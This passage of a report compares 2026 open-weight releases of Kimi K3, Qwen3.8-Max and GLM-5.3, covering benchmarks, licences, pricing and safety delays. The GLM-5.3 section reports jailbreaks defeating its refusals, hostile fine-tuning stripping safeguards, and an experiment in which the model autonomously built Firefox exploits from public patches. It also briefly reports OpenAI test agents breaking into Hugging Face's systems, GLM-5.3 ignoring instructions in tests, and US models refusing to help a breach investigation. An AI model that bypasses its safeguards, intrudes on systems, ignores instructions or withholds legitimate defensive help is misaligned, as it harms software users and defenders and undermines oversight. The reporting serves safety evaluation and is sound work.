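Once the weights were published, they could also be compared with the model on Moonshot's servers. The scores in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card mostly match those in the launch post, including all the coding results that appear in both. K3's scores rose on a few tests of office work and tool use, from 73.2 to 76.5 on Toolathlon and from 37.6 to 41.0 on APEX-Agents. The card's APEX-Agents score comes from a public leaderboard. These changes could come from a different test set-up and do not show that Moonshot published a different checkpoint.

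Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* provides better evidence. It compares K3 as served by Moonshot and by ten outside hosts on three tests, covering tool use, hard academic questions and long documents. With Moonshot's combined score set at 100%, the outside hosts scored between 95% and 101%, and four scored at least 100%. If Moonshot had published a much weaker model than the one it sold, all ten should have scored below 100%.

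The comparison is limited because Artificial Analysis was still updating it in October, when Moonshot might have been running a newer version than in July. The tests also measure ability, so they would not detect a difference in safeguards. But the results make it unlikely that the public received a substantially less capable K3.

### A stricter licence than K2's

Moonshot AI released K2 under a slightly modified version of the MIT licence, a short, permissive licence common in software. ScanCode LicenseDB's entry, *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, classes the modified version as permissive too. The modified licence's one extra condition required very large products to display the model's name. Moonshot AI kept that condition for K3 and added another for companies that sell access to models.

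| | K2, July 2025 | K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the licence | Modified MIT License | Kimi K3 License |
| Use, modification and sharing | Free, subject to the condition below | Free, subject to the two conditions below |
| Displaying the model's name | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Same thresholds |
| Selling access to the model | No further condition | Separate agreement with Moonshot if the company and its affiliates take in over $20 million in any 12 months |

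The new condition applies to businesses that let customers send their own requests to a model or fine-tune it. It does not cover an app that uses K3 for one built-in feature, or a service that only passes requests to another host. Companies of any size may use K3 internally without an agreement, as long as outsiders get no access to the model or its outputs.

The $20 million threshold applies to the total revenue of the company and its affiliates, from any source. A cloud company with $2 billion in annual revenue therefore needs an agreement even if it expects to earn only $10,000 from K3, while a start-up with $5 million can host K3 without one. A hosting business over the threshold needs the agreement before using K3 for any commercial purpose other than the exempt internal uses.

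Interconnected, a technology blog unrelated to Lambert's, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. It predicts that Moonshot will take a share of the hosts' revenue, and adds that signed contracts would give the US government more to regulate than a free download does.

Users argued about the label on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page. One said K3 was "not even open weights" because hosts needed permission, and another replied that a company that had spent so much on a model could fairly charge large businesses. K3 is open-weight in the usual sense, though under the G7's typology it would be "Weights Available AI". The dispute could not have started on 16 July, because the terms were still unknown and K2's licence was the obvious guide to them.

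Some reporting still relied on that guide after the upload. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reported on 28 July that K3 had a modified MIT licence.

Customers of an outside host may also face conditions that do not apply to people who download the model. Databricks, a data company that hosts Kimi models, calls them "proprietary" in its terms and forbids customers to use the outputs to build competing models. The K3 licence contains no such ban.

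### Did publication make K3 cheaper?

Lambert argued that strong open-weight models reduce the profits of closed developers and lower the price of a given level of ability. This usually happens through competition, because once the weights are public, any company with enough chips can offer the same model for less. K3 allows a fairly direct test of this, because Moonshot set a price before anyone else could sell the model.

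Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens of input, or $0.30 if its servers had recently processed and stored that input, and $15 per million tokens of output. On the day of the upload, Willison found seven companies offering K3 through OpenRouter, most of them at the same $3 and $15. Their quick start suggests that Moonshot's work with hosts during the wait had been useful.

To make later prices easier to compare, the table combines input and output prices using DeepInfra's mix of 70% stored input, 20% new input and 10% output tokens. With this assumed mix, Moonshot's prices come to $2.31 per million tokens.

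| Date in 2026 | Hosts compared | How many charged Moonshot's launch price | Lowest combined price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July | 7 on OpenRouter | Most | Not recorded |
| 17 November | 9 tracked by Artificial Analysis, including Moonshot | 8 | $2.05, or 11% less |
| Late November | 28 listings from 19 hosts on OpenRouter | 10 listings | $1.11, or 52% less |

DeepInfra, which Artificial Analysis did not track, charged about 5% less than Moonshot in November. By the end of the month, some hosts on OpenRouter had cut prices much further. The cheapest listing was also the busiest, with 14% of K3's traffic on OpenRouter.

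Publishing the weights may not fully explain the fall in prices. In October Moonshot launched a better model, K3.1 Pro, at $2 and $10, a third less than K3, so hosts still offering K3 had to compete with its replacement. The two November samples also cover different hosts, so prices may have fallen less suddenly than the table suggests.

The licence may be one reason prices held up for so long. A user on the Hugging Face page blamed it, reasoning that hosts which need Moonshot's permission cannot compete freely. Kimi K2.6, an older model released before Moonshot introduced the hosting condition, offers a rough comparison. Token Monopoly's *Best value Kimi K2.6 API providers*, an undated price tracker, lists 22 hosts for it, half of which undercut Moonshot, by up to 22% on a sample workload. This fits the complaint, but K3 is also a much bigger model, and high running costs alone would leave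 hosts less room for discounts.

Customers can also pay very different amounts at the same list price. On OpenRouter, hosts that all listed new input at $3 per million tokens charged an average of between $0.45 and $2.22 per million input tokens, depending on how much of the input they could treat as stored. Artificial Analysis measured an average cost per test task of $2.00 with Moonshot, compared with $1.18 and $4.14 with the outside hosts Makora and Parasail, so switching to an outside host could save money or double the bill.

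The benefits in speed and choice were clearer. In DeepInfra's November comparison, Moonshot produced 47 tokens per second, while Nebius, a cloud company, produced 228 at the same list price. Doubleword's *Kimi K3* page lists lower prices for customers who can wait for their results, including $1.50 for new input on jobs that may take up to 24 hours. If Moonshot ran out of capacity again, its customers could switch to another provider.

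### Was K3 open on 16 July?

The case for counting K3 as an open release before its weights were available depends on how likely Moonshot was to publish them. Moonshot had named a date less than two weeks away and given a practical reason for the wait. It also had a record of publishing weights. Willison's posts on K2, K2 Thinking and K2.5 all give the size of the files on Hugging Face, so those weights were already there when he wrote.

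Moonshot also had commercial reasons to keep its promise. According to Interconnected, Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones. Interconnected also wrote that Moonshot almost certainly needed other hosts to meet the demand for K3. A developer who started designing a product around K3 on 16 July was taking a reasonable risk.

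Moonshot's earlier releases showed that it was willing to publish weights, but they did not test whether it would keep to a date announced in advance. Moonshot met the date for K3, but the earlier releases were a poor guide to its licence. A hosting company that expected K2's terms would have wrongly assumed it could sell K3 without a contract.

The label also benefited Moonshot before it released the weights. By 27 July K3 had led a major leaderboard and, as Interconnected notes, reached the front page of *The New York Times*. When Moonshot halted new subscriptions in the meantime, would-be subscribers could only pay for its API or wait. If a model's weights are public, people can turn to another host when its developer runs out of chips.

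The arguments for the early label were good, but they supported only the claim that K3 would soon be open. Writing "weights promised by 27 July" would have given readers the same information without suggesting that they could already download the model. Tiny Core Studios did this in two sentences on 17 July.

### The same pattern with K3.1 Pro

Moonshot followed the same sequence with K3.1 Pro, launching it as a hosted service on 23 October and promising the weights by 4 November. Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page was live on Hugging Face by that date, with a separate licence named after the new model. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release the next day. The wait was 12 days, one more than for K3.

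Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* used a more specific label than before, introducing the model as "our most capable 3T-class open-weight model" although the weights were not yet available. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called it "soon-to-be" open weight. By then Moonshot had kept one promise to release weights, so there was more reason to trust the date than in July.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot had cut hacking data before releasing the weights. When a developer says it has limited a model's abilities for publication, users need to know whether the hosted version has the same limits. Alibaba's hosted version of Qwen3.8-Max, for example, differed from the published weights.

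## Qwen3.8-Max: published weights that differ from the hosted model

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, launched Qwen3.8-Max as a hosted service on 3 August 2026 and published weights on 12 August, within the week it had promised. But the published model, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, is text-only, although Alibaba had advertised the hosted model's second place on a leaderboard for image understanding. Like Kimi K3's users, Qwen's users had to wait for the weights and the licence terms, but they also had to find out which parts of the announced model they would get.

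### From "soon" to 12 August

Alibaba previewed the model on 19 July, three days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Subscribers could already use the preview in some of Alibaba's products. TechNode's *Alibaba outlines Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026) reported that the company had promised the weights "soon" but had not given benchmark results, architectural details or a release schedule.

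Alibaba's record was a weaker guide than Moonshot's. It had published many smaller Qwen models. But its top "Max" line, including the previous flagship, Qwen3.7-Max, had been available only as a service since it began in January 2025, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Alibaba (2026) first gave a timeframe for the weights at the full launch on Monday, 3 August, when it scheduled them for "next week", meaning 10 to 16 August. Some press coverage described the model as open before its weights were out. On 7 August, Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Plans To Charge Big Users of Its Next Open-Source AI Model* said that the weights "are available for download", five days before they were. SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba debuts Qwen3.8-Max model with 2.4T parameters* (2026) introduced the model as part of a series of open-source models, but added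 that Alibaba planned to open-source this one the following week.

Sources give different dates for the release of the weights. The best evidence is the news log that Qwen, Alibaba's model-building team, keeps on GitHub. It gives 12 August for the large model and 14 August for a much smaller one, Qwen3.8-27B. ModelScope, Alibaba's site for sharing models, announced the large model on 13 August. Internet Info Agency's *Alibaba Cloud Open-Sources Qwen3.8-2.4T Model Weights* (2026) reported this at 00:22, so the one-day difference probably comes from time zones.

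Two other accounts date the release of the weights too early. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* puts both downloads within a week of a 2 August launch. Vercel's customer page, *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, dates the open-weight version to 3 August, the day of the hosted launch. The weights came out nine days after the hosted launch and 24 days after the preview.

### What the download leaves out

Qwen's model card for the download describes the hosted Qwen3.8-Max as a version "based on" the published model, with more features. Both have 2.4 trillion parameters and use 95 billion of them for each token. The main differences are these:

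| Feature | Hosted Qwen3.8-Max | Published Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Can a user of the download add it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and video input | Yes | No, text only | Not by changing a setting, because the weights for it are missing |
| Answering without reasoning first | Yes | No, it always reasons first | No, but a lower effort setting shortens the reasoning |
| Default context length (how much text it can take in at once) | 1 million tokens | 262,144 tokens | Yes, up to about 1 million, given enough memory |
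| Built-in tools | Yes, supplied by Alibaba | No | Yes, by connecting other tools |

The most serious difference is the missing image input. vLLM's guide to running the model, *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, notes that the configuration file has no vision settings and that the download contains "zero vision tensors". Tensors are the blocks of numbers that make up the weights, so the files lack the part of the model that processes images. To restore image input, someone would have to train a replacement for that part and connect it to the rest of the model.

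The context length is easier to change. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that the download does not support the full million tokens, but vLLM's guide gives a command that raises the limit to 1,010,000. Longer requests need more memory. In one of vLLM's tests, the system had room for 506 simultaneous requests of about 9,000 tokens each, but only 25 at the default maximum of 262,144.

The published model's reasoning cannot be turned off, which makes it slow to respond. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B* reports a wait of about 121 seconds before the model began its answer on Alibaba's API, compared with a median of 18 seconds for open-weight models of similar size. Customers of the hosted Max can turn reasoning off for simple questions.

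Even people who use the published model may be running different versions of it. At its original precision, the model takes up 4.45 tebibytes (about 4.9 terabytes) and needs 24 Nvidia B300 chips. vLLM's guide therefore lists several compressed copies, some of which fit on eight chips. The smallest, from the software company Red Hat, also leaves out some of the model's experts. A customer of an outside host needs to know both the model's name and which copy the host runs.

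### A score the download cannot reproduce

In its launch statement, Alibaba advertised second place in Vision Arena, a blind leaderboard like WebDev Arena but for questions about images. The hosted model scored 1,301 points, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with 1,315. Alibaba promised the weights in the same statement but did not mention that they would lack vision.

Suppose an insurer wants a model to read photographed claim forms on its own servers. On 3 August it sees the ranking and the promise, and starts planning. On 12 August it downloads the weights and finds that the model cannot read the forms, because the download lacks the component that the hosted version uses to convert images into numbers the rest of the model can use.

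The insurer could have another program transcribe the form and pass the text to Qwen, but the result would then depend on both programs, and the score of 1,301 points would not apply to it. The published checkpoint has no Vision Arena score and cannot get one. The claim that an open-weight model had come second in vision was false on 3 August, and publishing the weights nine days later did not make it true.

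Other scores are harder to interpret. The hosted model came fourth on WebDev Code Arena, a leaderboard for building websites. Alibaba had trained it to look at the pages it produced and check them for mistakes. Vision could have helped its ranking only if the test let it see its own pages.

Qwen does not state which version it tested for the download's model card, where the results column is headed "Qwen3.8-Max", the name of the hosted product. A text-only model could take most of the card's 31 benchmarks, and several of the coding tests used a context of 256,000 tokens, which the download handles by default, so those scores may well hold for the published checkpoint.

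Safety results for the hosted model may not apply to the published weights either, because the tests also cover any filters that Alibaba runs around the model. Tests of image-based attacks are irrelevant to a version that does not accept images. None of the 31 benchmarks on the model card measures refusals or misuse, so a company that deploys the downloaded weights has to do its own safety testing.

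### Independent tests of the two versions

Artificial Analysis treated the two versions as separate models. Its *Qwen3.8 Max vs. GPT-5.1 (high)* lists the hosted version as proprietary, while its page for the downloadable version gives a release date of 12 August and marks the weights as open. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* treated them as one model and ranked Qwen3.8-Max second among open models using the hosted version's score of 58 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines several tests.

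The best available comparison comes from GDPval-AA, which tests models on realistic office work. The hosted model scored 1,739 in August, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*. The published checkpoint scored 1,628 in September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the 111-point gap means judges would prefer the hosted model's work about 65% of the time.

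This does not prove that the published weights handle text worse. The two scores are about a month apart, and such ratings change as new models are added. The hosted model may also have benefited from its vision. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, some of its tests include images for models that accept them, so the two versions do not always get the same material.

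A second result suggests the two versions have similar text abilities. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, Qwen reports 43.6% under the name Qwen3.8-Max, and Artificial Analysis measured 42% for the download. Differences in test set-up could easily explain a gap that small. Alibaba's API offers both versions, so a tester could settle the question by giving them the same text-only tasks on the same day.

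The Decoder reported that the hosted model scored 56 on Artificial Analysis's overall index. The published checkpoint later scored 40, but on a newer version of the index with different tests, so comparing the two scores directly would greatly overstate the difference between the models.

The comparison also became harder in September, when Alibaba replaced the hosted model with an update called Qwen3.8-Max-0902. TechNode reported that Alibaba had trained the update further for coding and office tasks, and that it rose 22 points to take first place on a leaderboard for building websites. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* lists the update's weights as unavailable. So "Qwen3.8-Max" came to refer to a better hosted model, while the downloadable weights remained the August version.

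If Qwen's description is accurate, the published checkpoint, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, is the text model at the core of the announced product. Alibaba kept its promise to publish weights when it released this checkpoint on 12 August, but the product it advertised on 3 August has never been open-weight. Alibaba deserves some credit for giving the download its own name and listing the differences on its model card, though doing so at the launch would have been more useful.

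### The licence

Alibaba wrote a new licence for the large model. It resembles the permissive MIT licence but adds two conditions. Very large products, defined by the same thresholds as for Kimi K3, must display the model's name. Companies that sell access to models or sell "AI work assistants", a category that includes coding assistants, must get a separate licence from Alibaba if they take in more than $50 million in any 12 months.

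Alibaba's threshold is higher than Moonshot's $20 million, but its condition covers more kinds of business. A company that builds a coding assistant on K3 without giving customers general access to the model needs no agreement with Moonshot. If it builds the same product on Qwen and is large enough, it needs an agreement with Alibaba.

Accounts of the licence differ on which revenue counts towards the $50 million threshold. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) and eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* refer to the aggregate revenue of the business, while *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* refers to the revenue of the service or assistant built on the model. A large software company would need permission before its new assistant had earned anything under the first reading, but not until the assistant's own revenue reached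 the threshold under the second.

The licence for another Qwen model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, gives some idea of what Alibaba means by a work assistant. It defines one as an independent product designed mainly for coding or office work, and excludes assistants that are only a feature of another kind of product and single-purpose tools such as translators. The Flash-Next licence has no revenue threshold, so even a start-up in either line of business needs permission for commercial use. The Max licence is less restrictive for small companies.

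Forkast found no geographic restrictions in the Max licence. Like K3, the download is "Weights Available AI" under the G7's labels. Qwen3.8-27B has the standard Apache 2.0 licence, without the two added conditions.

### Why Alibaba might keep features for its paid service

Qwen's model card does not explain why the download lacks vision. Some of the other differences have technical reasons. The built-in tools are programs that run on Alibaba's computers, so they can't be part of the weights. The shorter default context saves memory for people who don't need a million tokens.

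Alibaba also has commercial reasons to make the hosted version better. In the spring of 2026, the Financial Times' *China's Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI* reported that the company earned most of its AI-related cloud revenue from renting out chips and wanted to earn more from its own models. A free download with every feature would let other hosts compete for the same customers. The Next Web's *Alibaba unveils Qwen3.8-Max, its most capable model, closing on Moonshot in size* argues that open weights still help Alibaba because they attract developers, some of whom then pay to run their work on its cloud.

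The licence serves a similar purpose. Before the weights came out, Deccan Chronicle reported that Alibaba planned to ask major users for a share of their revenue from the model. The Next Web's *Alibaba wants to charge the biggest users of its ‘open’ AI model* presented this as a sign that Chinese developers were looking for ways to earn money from open releases. The aim is reasonable, since Alibaba has to recover the cost of training such a large model. Users also got more than they had from earlier Max models, whose weights Alibaba never published.

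A technical obstacle is a less likely explanation for the missing vision, because two days after the large model, Alibaba published Qwen3.8-27B with its full capabilities, including vision. The insurer with photographed claim forms could run this smaller model on its own servers. Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' index in August, six points below the hosted Max.

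## GLM-5.3: weights held back two weeks for safety work

Z.ai, a Beijing company known in China as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights on 28 August, as promised. Z.ai said the model had become unexpectedly good at attacking software, and that it wanted two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. It published little about that work, and outside testers later found the safeguards easy to get around. Moonshot, by contrast, had attributed the wait for Kimi K3's weights to technical work with hosting companies.

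### From the announcement to the upload

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. All the improvements came from post-training, the stage in which a developer trains a text-predicting model to carry out tasks. Z.ai wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that during this stage "cyber capability developed faster than we expected".

The surprise was only partial, because Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai wanted the model to get better at finding flaws, but did not intend it to become so much better at exploiting them.

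Early coverage in English suggested that few people could use GLM-5.3. Axios reported that only selected security partners had access, and *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a repost of a Wired article, described a limited release to trusted partners. The company's Chinese launch statement described wider access. According to *智谱发布 GLM-5.3* (杨, 2026), all subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan could use the model on launch day, several other companies' coding tools offered early access, and the API would open soon. Plans started at $18 a month, and the API was on sale before the weights were out. The partner programme may have given security firms something beyond this hosted access.

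KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German article of 29 August, reported that the weights had been on Hugging Face since 28 August. It also said that Z.ai had missed the announced date, but 28 August is two weeks after 14 August, so Z.ai was on time.

As with Kimi K3, the licence was unknown during the wait and differed from the previous model's. GLM-5.3 does not have the permissive MIT licence that GLM-5.2 had. The model has 753 billion parameters, and according to KIberblick, running it takes at least 217 gigabytes of memory. That is about 2.3 bits per weight, so the figure must refer to a heavily compressed copy.

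Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters, under the MIT licence while it was still holding back the large model's weights.

### What the cybersecurity scores measure

To attack a program through a flaw, someone has to find the flaw, show that it can make the program misbehave, and then build an exploit, which uses the misbehaviour to do something harmful such as stealing a file. Z.ai's three cybersecurity tests cover different parts of this process. The closed models in the table are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and all the figures come from Z.ai's model card.

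| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% (Fable 5) |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% (Fable 5) |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | 39 tasks | 130 tasks | 293 tasks (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

CyberGym covers the early part of the chain with 1,507 tasks based on known flaws in real software. The model has to confirm each flaw by triggering an error. GLM-5.3 solved about ten more tasks than Fable 5, but Z.ai ran the test once, and chance alone could move a score on this many tasks by about a percentage point, so the two models are effectively level. GLM-5.3 solved about 110 more tasks than GLM-5.2, a difference too large to explain by chance.

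A high score on CyberGym does not mean a model will find many dangerous new flaws. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an Italian analysis of the announcement, cites a result from CyberGym's developers. They recorded 759 crashes but, after checking them by hand, confirmed only nine previously unknown vulnerabilities.

ExploitBench covers the later part, with 41 tasks that require the model to develop an exploit for a real flaw in hardened software. It gives partial credit for milestones, so GLM-5.3's 54.4% does not mean that more than half of its attacks worked. In tests by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Kimi K3 scored 32% but never reached the most severe outcome, in which the attacker can run any code they like. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, reached that outcome on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

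GLM-5.3 completed 15% of ExploitGym's 869 tasks within six hours, and GLM-5.2 completed about 4%. GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models at confirming flaws but was well behind them at turning flaws into attacks.

Later outside tests supported the claim of a large jump. In an assessment published on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute rated GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave the model 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate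 tests.

### What Z.ai did in the two weeks

Z.ai explained its aim most clearly in its Chinese statement, where it said it would harden the model before releasing the weights, to limit the model's potential for attack as far as possible while preserving its value for defence. According to Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks.

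The aim is hard to achieve because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. A defender also has to find the flaw, and often has to build a working exploit to convince the software's maker that the flaw is serious. A model that refuses to do this is much less useful to defenders. Hugging Face had this problem while investigating a breach that involved OpenAI's models. According to Axios, US frontier models refused to help, so the company used GLM-5.2.

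Researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six Chinese security teams, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, took part in testing, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Together with Z.ai, they found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. The article describes more than 1,000 of these as medium to high risk, while Axios describes the same group as critical and high.

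These results were public by 16 August, two days into the wait, so most of the work behind them must have preceded it. They are evidence of what the model could do to other people's software, but they don't cover how well its own safeguards would hold against someone trying to remove them. DeepLearning.AI's article says vetted security partners also took part in the evaluation during the two weeks, but Z.ai's model card includes no results from them.

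The model card's footnotes explain the time limits and settings for each benchmark, but the card does not describe the hardening. It also reports nothing like OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss, in which researchers fine-tuned the model as an attacker would. The CyberGym and ExploitBench scores are the same as at the launch, and one footnote dates a coding result to 14 August. Either the hardening did not change the model's attack skills, or Z.ai did not rerun the tests on the hardened version. In both cases, the card gives no evidence that the two weeks of safety work made the weights less dangerous.

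Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. He took the delay as a sign that Chinese practice was becoming more sophisticated. Concordia AI has an interest here, since it wrote its framework for managing open-weight risks with Z.ai. The precedent still matters because a company that says its model is dangerous enough to delay invites questions about what it did during the delay.

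### Which protections survive the download

The trained refusals are the only protection Z.ai listed that comes with the weights. The company acknowledged on X that it could not control what people did with the model after publication. The table compares how each kind of protection works on the hosted service and in a copy held by someone who wants to misuse the model.

| Protection | On Z.ai's servers | In a downloaded copy | After hostile fine-tuning |
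|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing who gets access | Z.ai can refuse or ban a customer | Gone | Gone |
| Screening requests and monitoring use | Z.ai can block a task or investigate it | Gone, unless the new operator installs its own | Gone |
| Training the model to refuse | Works against some requests | Still present | Easily removed |
| Leaving out dangerous knowledge or skills | Works | Still present | Harder to undo, but training or outside tools can restore some of it |
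| Fixing the software that attackers would target | Works | Works | Works |

A company that runs its own copy of GLM-5.3 can add some of the safeguards the download lacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes Shieldstral, a small open-weight model from the French developer Mistral that screens text and images against written rules. A bank could place Shieldstral in front of GLM-5.3 to stop staff or customers from misusing the model, but this would not stop attackers with their own copy, because they would not install it.

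GLM-5.3's refusals were easy to bypass even before anyone removed them. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at Anthropic in which simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so it benefits from this comparison. But in July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had already described the previous model's performance on safeguards and security as mixed, and Z.ai had only two weeks between launching GLM-5.3 and releasing its weights.

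Closed models have weak safeguards too. The non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in models from xAI and Google. These are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. As The Next Web notes, xAI and Google can still patch these jailbreaks, but Z.ai lost that option for downloaded copies on 28 August.

Removing skills from the weights would have lasted longer than adding refusals, but it was a poor fit for this model. GLM-5.3's hacking ability came largely from the same kind of training that made it good at programming, so removing the hacking ability would probably have weakened its programming too. The base model was also already public as GLM-5.2, so another well-funded team could in principle have repeated the post-training and recovered any skills Z.ai removed.

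Software fixes still work even if someone modifies the model's weights, so the value of a delay depends heavily on how many flaws defenders can find and repair before it ends.

### The Firefox experiment

Two months after the release, researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, measured how quickly GLM-5.3 could exploit software fixes that had not yet reached users. Mozilla publishes changes to the source code of its Firefox browser before it ships them in an update. Until users install that update, a skilled reader can learn from the published fix where the old version is weak. Security specialists call this interval the patch gap.

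Exploiting a publicly fixed security flaw used to take a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) summarise an experiment designed to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. They gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information that was public on the day that version was released. After a first instruction, the model worked alone for up to 48 hours. It succeeded if it built a web page that could take a file from the computer of anyone who opened the page, without the visitor clicking or downloading anything.

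GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions tested. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) lists them as every version current between 17 September and 26 October, and dates the full report to 29 October. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. A real attacker could have used the same access to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

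Several details make the result less alarming than it seems from the price. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment, and a novice would not start with either. The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, so later attacks of this kind should be harder. The researchers spent about another $100,000 on Google's Chrome browser without success, though they do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better prompts or stronger models.

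No safeguards hindered the researchers. They told the model the task was a security exercise but otherwise behaved as an attacker would, and neither Z.ai nor any other company that served the model to them refused or intervened. They used the model through paid APIs, so they did not need to download the weights or fine-tune anything.

That last point complicates the case for holding back weights. If Z.ai's screening was no stricter in August than during the experiment, a paying customer could have tried the same thing while the weights were still private. Better screening on Z.ai's servers would have helped then, but much less after 28 August, when an attacker whom Z.ai turned away could go to another host or rent chips to run a copy.

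### How much a two-week delay can achieve

A short delay helps defenders most with flaws they can find and fix before it ends. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, so if a tester had found a Firefox flaw at the start of Z.ai's delay and Mozilla had repaired it then, the fix could have reached users before the weights were released. Z.ai tried to use the model this way by launching OpenVuln, a service that scans code for vulnerabilities with GLM-5.3, and a programme through which volunteer maintainers of open-source software could have their code checked.

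Two weeks is far too short for most of the rest. The 2,436 flaws averaged about nine per project, and someone has to confirm each one, write a repair, test it and persuade users to install it. Security researchers have usually given software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Anthropic gave defenders a much longer head start with Claude Mythos Preview, the first model it judged able to build sophisticated exploits on its own. It limited the model to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Five months later, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with similar abilities had arrived.

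The Firefox result shows a different limit. Every new batch of published fixes reopens the patch gap, and the first version in the experiment came out 20 days after GLM-5.3's weights, so patching in August could not have closed the gap that opened in September. Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and then ship them faster. Weekly updates may still be too slow against a model that needs between 12 and 48 hours. A delay can give companies a reason to start on these changes, but few could finish them in two weeks.

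Most of the time defenders had to prepare came from the lag between closed and open models. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This lag is a form of adaptation buffer, the time society has to prepare before a capability becomes freely available. The two-week delay is about a fourteenth as long.

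A short delay suits testing better than patching. US and UK government institutes evaluated Kimi K3 in July 2026, the month it launched, so a focused test of a new model's hacking skills can take two weeks or less. The main outside assessments of GLM-5.3 came too late to affect its release. CAISI published its findings on 17 September, 20 days after Z.ai released the weights, and described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic followed 12 days later, and Irregular and the Japanese institute at the end of October. Z.ai could have given one or two of these groups the final checkpoint on 14 August and waited for their results.

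The delay also gave security teams advance warning, since they learned on 14 August what was coming and when. Three days later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI has a commercial interest in that argument, and its own test agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems a few weeks earlier. But two weeks is enough time for a company that reads such a warning to check which of its systems are out of date.

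Critics can fairly object that the hosted launch made the capability available before the safety work was done. Anyone could use GLM-5.3 for $18 on the day Z.ai said it needed hardening. Z.ai could still monitor its customers and cut them off during the wait, but that helps only if it intervenes, and the Firefox experiment gives little reason to trust its monitoring.

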